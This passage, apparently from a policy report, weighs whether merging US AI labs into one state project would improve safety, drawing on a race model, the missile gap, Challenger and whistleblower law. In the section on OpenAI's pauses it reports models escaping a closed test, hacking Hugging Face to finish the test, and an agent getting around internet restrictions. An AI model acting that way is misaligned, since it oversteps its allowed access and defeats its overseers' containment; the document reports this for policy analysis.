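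Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all the teams have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival, so its expected payoff rises by εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop lowering s when these two effects are equal, at s = μ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

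The table applies the model's formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, e = 1 | Everyone knows every team's capability, e = 1 | Nobody knows any team's capability, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, a result that surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. The strongest team then sets its safety level at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so it takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead. This formalizes the claim that a larger lead allows more safety. American labs are probably closer to the second column of percentages than the first, because anyone can compare their released models, though each lab has to guess what its rivals haven't released.

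Armstrong and colleagues advised encouraging teams to merge. They found one exception, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. But with enmity at 0.5, five teams are safer than two only once the risk is already below about 5%.

Nobody knows μ or e for real labs, so the model is more useful for showing what a merger would have to change than for forecasting risk. In the first formula, enmity and the number of teams matter only through their product, so halving enmity lowers the risk as much as halving the number of teams. With four American labs and one Chinese lab, all with enmity of 0.4, the risk is 50%. Merging the American labs leaves two teams, and the risk falls to zero if enmity stays the same. But if the merger turns a commercial race into a contest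 between two governments and enmity rises to 1, the risk returns to 50%.

The model also doesn't show how safe a real team without rivals would be. In the model, such a team chooses complete safety, but only because rivalry is the sole reason to cut corners. Budgets, deadlines and impatient superiors can also lead real teams to cut corners.

### Rivalry inside one project, and rules for several

In their Forethought analysis of a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that a merger would reduce racing between American labs, but they expect the effect to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still race each other, as Korolev's and Chelomey's bureaus did inside the Soviet state. Competition can also push companies towards safety, because they look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem responsible and try to sell products that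 customers trust. The need to win customers' trust improves safety only if customers can tell which model is safer. They can probably tell when a chatbot gives bad advice, but not how a model behaved in an internal test.

The government could also restrain labs with rules instead of merging them. Forethought suggests requiring a central body's approval before a lab trains a much more capable model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a system might grow, with companies first notifying the government of big training runs, then submitting risk assessments, and eventually needing permission.

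Belfield's plan used a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, which would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Regulators would instead need to measure what a model can do or look at a company's research as a whole, and the United States has not tried either.

Another argument for merging the labs is that fewer labs would mean fewer chances for disaster. If each of four labs had an independent 10% chance of building a catastrophic model, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. As noted earlier, the same calculation supports having several labs search for good ideas. The figure would be lower if the labs tend to make the same mistakes. The argument is strongest if one bad model would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and weaker if other labs' models could help contain that model.

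### OpenAI's two pauses

The safety case for merging would be weaker if competing companies could slow down on their own, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. In July two of its models escaped from a closed test, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. They were looking for material to help them finish the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI immediately paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "critical" hacking skills under its own safety framework.

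On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it collected evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

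Anthropic had said four days earlier that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival carried on, although a company afraid of losing the race would normally keep going. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and that Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought more researchers would have left if it had not paused. If he is right, competition for staff pushed the company towards caution.

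The second pause came a month later. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an AI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI then stopped giving frontier models any internet access during training, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

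The pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks during a fierce race, and OpenAI was still one of the leading labs in December. But both pauses followed an incident, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so another scandal could have been expensive. The August announcement had described new barriers between risky work and the internet, but an agent got past the restrictions within weeks. OpenAI may have restarted too early because of its competitors, or it may have missed a weakness that a state lab would have missed too. We can't tell from either pause whether a company would stop for a year, the sort of delay that supporters of a single project have in mind.

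Sam Altman said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Coordination is legally risky because American law treats an agreement between competitors to limit output much like price-fixing. A company may pause by itself, and its rivals may copy it, but they may not agree among themselves to slow down.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks between the labs. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that safety work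 need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

Altman is right about the kind of pause his company took. Amodei's request matters more for long pauses, which a company may be willing to take only if its rivals stop too. A merged lab could pause without an agreement between competitors that might break antitrust law. But the government could also make a joint pause possible without a merger. Congress could order one, and the Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The Trump administration used that power in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. The labs' White House accord, which is only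 "morally binding", could be the starting point for such an agreement.

### What China would do

Supporters of a single project also want a bigger lead over China, so that the United States can pause without falling behind. A merger could produce that lead if China does not respond. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and a merger doubles their pace. After a year, the merged lab would have made two years of progress at the old pace, and China one. It would then be eighteen months ahead and could stop for that long before China caught up.

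If China also merges its labs and doubles its pace, the United States is still ahead by the same amount of progress as at the start, but China can cover it in three months instead of six. An equal speedup in both countries therefore shortens the time available for a pause.

Forethought expects China to speed up in response to an American merger of labs. It also thinks a project the government had justified as a way to beat China would be politically harder to stop, even with a comfortable lead. Forethought acknowledges that its view could be wrong because American export controls limit China's supply of chips, so China might not gain as much as the United States. Beijing already influences its labs without owning them, so it may see no reason to copy an American merger. Nobody has good evidence on how China would respond, and the whole argument about a lead depends on it.

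### The missile gap

The United States has already raced a rival that it wrongly thought was ahead. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

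The table gives American intelligence estimates of Soviet ICBM strength.

| When analysts made the estimate | Date it covered | Air Force | Other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | 500 missiles | CIA: 100 |
| 1960 | Mid-1961 | About 200 missiles | Army and Navy: about 50 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1961 (Air Force), September 1961 (others) | About 50 launchers | 10 to 25 launchers |

The Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The United States had put its first Atlas missile into service in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet ICBM went on duty, and never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviets during the supposed missile gap. By 1963 American analysts had found only four launchers for the first Soviet model, all at one site, according to an estimate the State Department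 later published. The missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Soviet leaders seem to have decided to wait for a better one.

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history (Bird and Bird), blames American overestimates of Soviet missile numbers on Soviet secrecy and boasting, poor intelligence and biased analysis. Khrushchev said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and politicians treated that as the number they would build. The Air Force, which stood to get most of the money for new missiles, produced the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, produced the lowest.

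In response, the United States started or sped up about a dozen programmes for long-range attack at the same time. Not all of this was a mistake, since the Soviets did have a working missile, and the US air force had been building Atlas and Titan since before Sputnik. American intelligence had also been wrong in 1949, but by underestimating the Soviets, who tested an atomic bomb several years earlier than the CIA expected.

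Spy satellites settled the question. The first successful one, in August 1960, photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel, also provided intelligence, reporting that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961 a new *National Intelligence Estimate*, since published by the State Department, cut the figure sharply, though the Air Force dissented.

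By then the government knew that it was ahead, but it did not use its lead to slow down much. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara (1967), who was defence secretary throughout the build-up, counted 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 launchers on submarines. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 because Congress would find it acceptably large, not because he could show that the country needed that many. So the false gap was not the only cause of the build-up. In an interview for the National Security Archive, McNamara said that the United States had planned for what the Soviets were capable of and had ended up with more than it needed. He thought this had spurred the Soviets into a massive build-up. Forethought fears a similar response from China.

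The missile gap is evidence against the idea that a state with a lead will use it to be more careful. It is weaker evidence about AI accidents, because a surplus missile in a silo is much less likely to cause a disaster than a hurried training run. It also shows that the race model leaves out exaggeration. Ignorant teams are safer in the model because they all know the true odds, whereas in 1957 ignorance let people who wanted more missiles supply the numbers.

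The United States knows far more about Chinese AI today than it knew about Soviet missiles during the Cold War, partly because Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and test. If a merger of American labs led China to combine its own labs and keep their best models secret, American officials would have less evidence for judging China's progress. Those officials would probably include people with a reason to overestimate the Chinese threat, because their own project depended on it.

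### Who would control the project

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the AI companies that would begin with a pilot, later absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that it would be safer, more secure, more legitimate and harder to misuse than a project run by one country or by big technology companies. Allies might also correct American mistakes. British analysts, for example, made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs than the Americans did, with much the same evidence.

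But Belfield assumes that progress will keep coming mainly from more compute, and grants that his plans would be much less compelling if better algorithms mattered more. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress in 2026 suggests that algorithms do matter more. The United States also seems to have little reason to share control with allies that are well behind it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of losing control of AI as high both under a US national project and under light regulation of private labs. They think a national project would carry less risk of misuse than light regulation, because it would keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but more risk of war. They prefer an international agreement that could halt frontier development altogether. Both are unusually worried about losing control of AI, and they work at the Machine Intelligence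 Research Institute, which thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction if companies built it soon.

Forethought is very uncertain but concludes that centralizing is probably harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have more resources than any lab has now, and no Western rival with comparable AI. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker tools. A president could also supervise one project much more closely than five. A small group inside the project might secretly train the models to be loyal to them, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover it. In the worst case, the group could use the models to seize power permanently.

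Congress could write limits into the project's charter, such as a duty to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Forethought doubts that these limits would last, because they would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that refuses to sell its best model loses money to its rivals, but a state monopoly would face no penalty for refusing unless someone enforced the rule.

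Whether a merger's safety gains outweigh the added risk of dictatorship depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose that a merger would cut the risk of losing control by a fifth and add five percentage points to the risk of a lasting dictatorship. If the risk of losing control is 10%, the merger lowers it by two points and is a bad trade. If the risk is 50%, the merger lowers it by ten points and is a good one. Forethought puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10% and says that a much higher figure could change its conclusion. But Barnett and Scher, who put the risk far higher, do not think a national project would reduce it to an acceptable level, so a high estimate alone does not justify a merger.

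Forethought thinks that how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several. Regulating several labs well and running one well would both require a competent government, so if Washington cannot regulate the labs well, it would probably struggle to run one safely too. This weakens the case of people who support a state project because they doubt Washington's ability to regulate.

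## Dissent when there is one employer and much is secret

Even a competent government would learn about many of an AI project's problems only if the staff spoke up. Researchers often see a model misbehave long before any inspector does, and some will disagree with what their managers do about it. Whether they object depends partly on what they would risk by objecting.

### Leaving and speaking up

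Dissent is open disagreement with an organization's decisions by people inside it. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who think an organization is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, so they may complain first.

Managers listen more carefully to someone who could easily leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most go first, and the organization loses its best critics. Hirschman saw this in Nigeria, where the state railway lost business to lorries and hardly improved, because the customers most likely to complain had already switched and the government covered the losses. He concluded that a monopoly may sometimes improve faster when its customers have no alternative than when it faces a little competition.

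There might be more dissent inside a single AI project than inside today's labs. Anthropic exists because senior OpenAI staff left over disagreements about safety, as jhallard recounts. OpenAI lost some of its most safety-minded people, and the race gained a competitor. In a merged lab, those staff would have had to stay and argue, which is an advantage only if people can do so without losing their careers.

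### What changes for a worried researcher

If a researcher at a private lab believes that its new model deceives its testers, she can join a competitor within weeks if she works in California, which does not enforce contracts that stop staff from working for rivals.

After a full merger, a dissenting researcher would have no American competitor to join. She could go to a university that lacks the chips for frontier work, join a foreign lab, or leave the field. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside the government. If Congress passed a similar law for AI, it could stop her from continuing her research elsewhere. Her managers would also have less reason to fear her departure, because no rival would gain from it.

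If the project is secret, a dissenting employee's job depends on a security clearance. Officials do not need to fire her, because she cannot do the work once they suspend her clearance. She would have little chance of overturning their decision. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance.

She would also struggle to convince anyone outside the project, because her evidence is the model's test logs, which would be classified. Without the logs she could only describe her concern, and taking them out would be a crime. Even inside the project, the colleagues best able to check her reading of the logs might not have clearance for that part of the work.

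A company can dismiss or sue an employee who discloses secret information, but the government can also prosecute her. The Espionage Act of 1917 allows up to ten years in prison for each count, and courts have not let defendants argue that their disclosure served the public. The agency that employed her and the prosecutors who charged her would answer to the same president.

Merging the labs leaves researchers who object with no rival employer to join, and secrecy keeps them from showing the public their evidence. A government could do one without the other. If a publicly owned lab published its test results, its researchers could still make their case in public, even with no other lab to join. Researchers at competing private labs with a lot of classified work could change employers but might not be able to explain why.

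Secrecy would probably drive some people away before they had anything to complain about. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a forum post arguing that states should publish their safety methods, quotes former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, who expected government limits on publishing to lead a significant number of researchers to "choose a different place to work". Those researchers might include the ones most used to arguing in public.

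### The purge of the rocket institute

Open dissent was common at the main Soviet rocket institute, later called NII-3, until the police ended it. Harrison traces the quarrel to 1933, when the state merged a Leningrad laboratory that made rocket weapons with a Moscow group of space enthusiasts led by Korolev. The director, Ivan Kleimenov, who came from the weapons side, cut back work on liquid-fuelled rockets because he thought it had little military use. In May 1934 Korolev and an engineer called Korneev complained to party and army officials. Kleimenov sacked Korneev, but in 1935 Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the army's armaments chief, set up the bureau KB-7 for Korneev and other dissidents. Although the state owned everything, an engineer could fall out with his boss and find another because there were several sources of money.

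The rocket engineers' protection depended on Tukhachevsky, whom the police arrested in May 1937 and the state soon executed. In June Korneev sent Stalin slanderous allegations about Kleimenov, which kept the police away from KB-7 for a time. That autumn the police began arresting people at the rocket institute, starting with Kleimenov. The authorities accused its leaders of wasting public money on useless dreams of rocket-powered flight. In June 1938 officials suspended work on a rocket glider that Korolev and Glushko had designed. A few days later the police arrested Korolev, who was sentenced to ten years' forced labour for sabotage.

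By the end of 1938 the state had stopped every rocket project for aircraft and ordered the institute to concentrate on shells and mortars. Officials later revived the glider, which flew in 1940 without its designers, and other people got the credit. The purge did not settle who had been right about rockets, because it destroyed people on both sides of the argument, including Georgy Langemak, who had designed the rocket artillery that the army wanted.

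Accusations were also a way to take over other people's work. A project that someone else had already funded was cheap to acquire, and a bidder could blame its failures on its current leaders. The geophysicists who urged Molotov to concentrate jet research in KB-7 also told him that "enemies of the people", including Langemak, had resisted jet engines. They accused another designer of creating working conditions "bordering on mockery". Their bid failed, and when KB-7 ran out of money, its staff turned on one another and then on Korneev, whom the police also arrested. Harrison cites the historian Asif Siddiqi, who explains that the fighting was more bitter because budgets were too small to settle the technical uncertainties.

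The security service put many of the surviving designers to work in prison bureaus. It held Tupolev and other aircraft designers at a Moscow factory, and rocket engineers at an engine plant in Kazan. Korolev wrote from prison to the prosecutor, the security chief Lavrenty Beria and Stalin, but none of them helped him. He got out of the Kolyma labour camps because Tupolev, a prisoner himself, wanted to recruit him. Tupolev's imprisoned team designed the Tu-2, a successful wartime bomber, so people who could neither leave nor safely object still did excellent work on a well-defined task.

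Scientists who remained free could sometimes hide their work. By one account, Abram Ioffe, who ran a physics institute in Leningrad, gave young atomic researchers a laboratory with "Stockroom" on the door, and party inspectors walked past it. Hiding may have saved valuable research, but in an AI project it would also conceal dangerous experiments from safety inspectors.

Fear of arrest explains much of what happened at the institute, and no democracy would bring terror of this kind. But the competition for a single source of funding could carry over in a milder form. When the same officials fund every team, a warning about one team's work is also an argument for giving its budget to another. Because ambitious people then have a reason to make dishonest warnings, officials have a reason to discount honest ones. AI safety complaints would be especially hard to judge, because researchers often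 disagree about which methods of controlling a model work.

Dependence on patrons could also carry over to a state AI project. Korneev lost his protector when Tukhachevsky fell, and a safety team could be left unprotected whenever a president replaced the official who backed it. Rivals would probably accuse each other of lax security rather than sabotage, because the leaders of an American project racing China would take that charge most seriously.

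### Oppenheimer's clearance

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, chaired a committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission after the war. In October 1949 the committee opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds and partly because nobody had a design that was likely to work. President Truman ordered the programme anyway, and Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951.

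In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his communist friends and relatives, whom officials had known about when they cleared him in 1943 and again in 1947. The new charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it. At the hearing in spring 1954, his lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The FBI was tapping Oppenheimer's phone and told the commission what he and his lawyers discussed.

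The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, with the majority citing his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commissioners upheld the result four to one on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. Their majority relied on his character and associations and denied that his opinions on the bomb had counted against him. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

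Oppenheimer did not go to prison, and he kept his job running a research institute in Princeton, but he could no longer see the information he needed to advise the government. It is hard to measure how many other scientists kept quiet as a result, but some clearly did not. Hans Bethe, who had also opposed the crash programme and testified for Oppenheimer, went on to advise President Eisenhower and argue for a ban on nuclear tests.

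Teller was a dissenter too. He left Los Alamos in 1951 because he thought it was pursuing the hydrogen bomb too slowly, and with support from the air force and members of Congress he persuaded the government to open a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952. So a state that owns all the work can still give dissenters somewhere else to go. This one did so for Teller, who wanted to go faster, but withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance after he had advised restraint. These are only two people, but a government that builds an AI project to beat China would have a similar reason to favor dissenters who want to go faster.

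The government can still use security clearances against critics, even those who have left it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, who as head of the federal cybersecurity agency had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Trump also ordered them to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked. Krebs resigned from the company a week later.

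### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle programme was not secret, but it had a single customer, NASA, and a single supplier of booster rockets, Morton Thiokol of Utah. Thiokol built each booster in segments and sealed the joints with pairs of rubber O-rings. At ignition, pressure bent the joints open slightly. The rings had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second to keep the burning gas in, and rubber springs back more slowly when it is cold.

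In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its booster joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, inspected the used boosters and found that hot gas had got past some of the inner sealing rings. In July he warned his managers in writing that a failed joint would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a team to fix the seals, but it could not get the staff and materials it needed, and in October one member began a memo with "HELP!"

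NASA planned to launch *Challenger* on 28 January 1986, after a night well below freezing. On the evening of the 27th, Thiokol's engineers told NASA on a conference call not to launch with the joints colder than 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that they were inventing a new rule on the eve of a launch and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Another NASA manager, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

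Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson repeated their case until it was clear that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend a launch, without asking the engineers to vote. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

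Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so a vice-president in Utah signed and faxed it. McDonald kept arguing for a delay because of the cold, the ice on the launch pad and the rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. Mulloy told him the decision was not his concern. The officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the engineers' objections. The next morning a joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

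President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate. At a closed session in February, McDonald stood up and told its members that Thiokol had first recommended against launching. Boisjoly gave them his memos. Thiokol then took away McDonald's responsibilities and kept Boisjoly away from NASA. After Rogers condemned this in public and members of Congress threatened the company's contracts, Thiokol put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Boisjoly went on sick leave in the summer of 1986 and never returned. A judge dismissed his lawsuit against Thiokol in 1988, partly because NASA had known of the engineers' objections and so could hardly claim that Thiokol had deceived it.

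The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its recommendation on the Challenger launch "to accommodate a major customer". The company was negotiating its next booster contract, and NASA was considering a second supplier. Thiokol's engineers, as private employees, were free to quit, but only speaking up could stop a launch the next morning. A researcher who objects to a training run that is about to start would be in the same position, whoever owned the lab.

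The aftermath is more encouraging for a state project. A presidential commission and Congress, both outside NASA, forced a government contractor to restore a dissenter to an important job. But they acted only after seven people had died, and Boisjoly's career at the company was over.

### Five years of damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the Challenger disaster. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and that the trouble had begun long before the launch. She called it the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept warning signs as normal. She concluded that managers silencing engineers was not the main explanation for the disaster.

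The shuttle's designers had expected no damage to the O-rings. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They cut notches deeper than the erosion into test rings, found that the rings still sealed under pressure, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights damaged the rings more, they repeated the reasoning, and each successful flight seemed to confirm it. In August 1985 Thiokol told NASA headquarters that the joint needed fixing but that the shuttle could safely keep flying in the meantime. The engineers who objected on 27 January had worked within this reasoning for years.

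Vaughan also described what she called structural secrecy. Few people saw all the evidence, without anyone having to hide it, because the work was split among many offices and reports got shorter as they went up. The engineers' case that night was also incomplete. They knew of a damaged seal from a flight at 75°F, which seemed to undercut their argument about cold, and they did not compare the damaged flights with the undamaged ones. That comparison would have shown damaged seals on all four launches with joints below 65°F and on three of about twenty warmer ones.

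The two explanations overlap but suggest different remedies. If managers overrode people who were right, the programme needed a way for engineers to reach the officials who made the final decision. That would probably have postponed this launch, since even Hardy would not go against a contractor's advice. But the shuttle would then have flown on a warmer day with the same bad joint, and Vaughan explains why almost nobody at NASA or Thiokol was demanding that flights stop. Protecting dissenters does not help if the whole group has stopped worrying. NASA lost *Columbia* in 2003 after years of accepting another kind of damage.

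A single AI project would be more exposed to this kind of drift than several labs with different habits. A researcher who moves from one lab to another may be shocked by something her new colleagues no longer notice. Classification would add deliberate secrecy to the kind that organizational structure already creates, because it divides information among people who may not discuss it. Having several labs helps less if they all normalize the same things, as labs with shared staff and similar methods may.

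### Dissent in the AI labs

Staff at frontier labs have made their strongest protests by leaving. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that in one week of February 2026, several more researchers quit in protest or went public with their fears, and OpenAI broke up its mission alignment team, whose job was to ensure that AGI would benefit everyone.

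Leaving can also be a way to speak up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in 2026, wrote online that his employer and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Fortune, September 2026). Within days, senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people with knowledge of the talks said his resignation was a large part of the motive. Coxon could say why he was leaving, and readers could compare his account with what the companies had disclosed. Someone who left a classified project might have to resign without explaining why.

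Companies have tried to buy silence too. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after journalists covered the story. That June, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that whistleblower laws did not help because most of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

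OpenAI changed its policy after bad publicity, but the government's version of such an agreement is stricter and has held up in court. People with access to classified information sign a lifelong promise not to disclose it, and many must submit their books and articles for review before publication. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all the earnings from a memoir by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, because he had skipped the review. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets.

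*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes widespread dissent inside the labs in late 2026, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

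OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security. Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the article how common their view is. But the companies did not deny the problem. In a classified project, similar conversations with a journalist could have led to prosecutions.

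Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders could not test such models, so employees would be the main witnesses to how they behaved. A private lab could therefore have much of the secrecy of a state project without any government involvement, though employees who objected could still move to a rival.

American law gives these employees little protection. California's SB 53, the main state law on frontier AI, covers warnings about a "catastrophic" risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The law now protects mainly staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who happened to find a problem might not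 qualify.

Proving retaliation is difficult even where a law applies. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect AI staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Twenty-two groups wrote to the Senate in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly the same protections, with contractors included, to the annual defence bill.

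### What federal employees have

People who favor a state project can fairly reply that federal employees already have the protection that Grassley wants for AI staff. The Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same "substantial and specific" standard but covers only government employees. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's models might break out of their test and reach Hugging Face. It is unclear whether any current law would have protected that person for warning the government. A civil servant who gave the same warning about a government model would have a much stronger claim to protection.

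Federal agencies also have inspectors general, who can read classified documents, question staff and report to Congress. No lab has an equivalent that outsiders could rely on. A separate law gives some protection to federal contractors' employees who report serious dangers connected with federal work, so soft nationalization through government contracts could leave lab staff better protected than they are now.

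These protections are weakest in the intelligence agencies, where a secret AI project would probably be run. The Whistleblower Protection Act excludes the CIA, the National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies, and the contractor law excludes their contractors. Staff at these agencies have separate channels, mainly through inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, but they have less power to challenge retaliation in court.

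The official channels do sometimes work. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained to an inspector general, Michael Atkinson, about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. Atkinson judged the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress at first, but members received it in September, about six weeks after the officer filed it, and the House impeached Trump that December. Trump fired Atkinson the following April. In January 2025 he fired about 17 inspectors general in one night. A judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

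Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, thought that it was wasting huge sums on a surveillance system called Trailblazer while ignoring a cheaper one that protected Americans' privacy better. He told his superiors, congressional investigators and the Defense Department's inspector general, and later spoke to a newspaper reporter. The inspector general's report supported many of the criticisms, and the agency abandoned Trailblazer in 2006. In 2010 the government charged Drake with ten felonies, half of them under the Espionage Act. Prosecutors later dropped all ten charges and he pleaded guilty to one minor computer offence, but by then he had lost his career in intelligence.

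Official channels for dissent depend on staff being able to report to someone who does not run the project. The new frontier-AI bills would provide such people for private labs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. A worried researcher could talk to an evaluator her employer could not fire. In a state project both would work for the government, so she would need an equivalent outside the executive branch, such as a congressional office with its own technical staff and clearances that the project could not revoke.

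## Finding and correcting mistakes

A researcher's warning helps only if someone acts on it. Correcting a mistake means detecting it, reporting it to people with the power to act, and changing course. Any of these steps can fail. Thiokol's engineers detected the danger to *Challenger* and reported it, but their managers did not change course.

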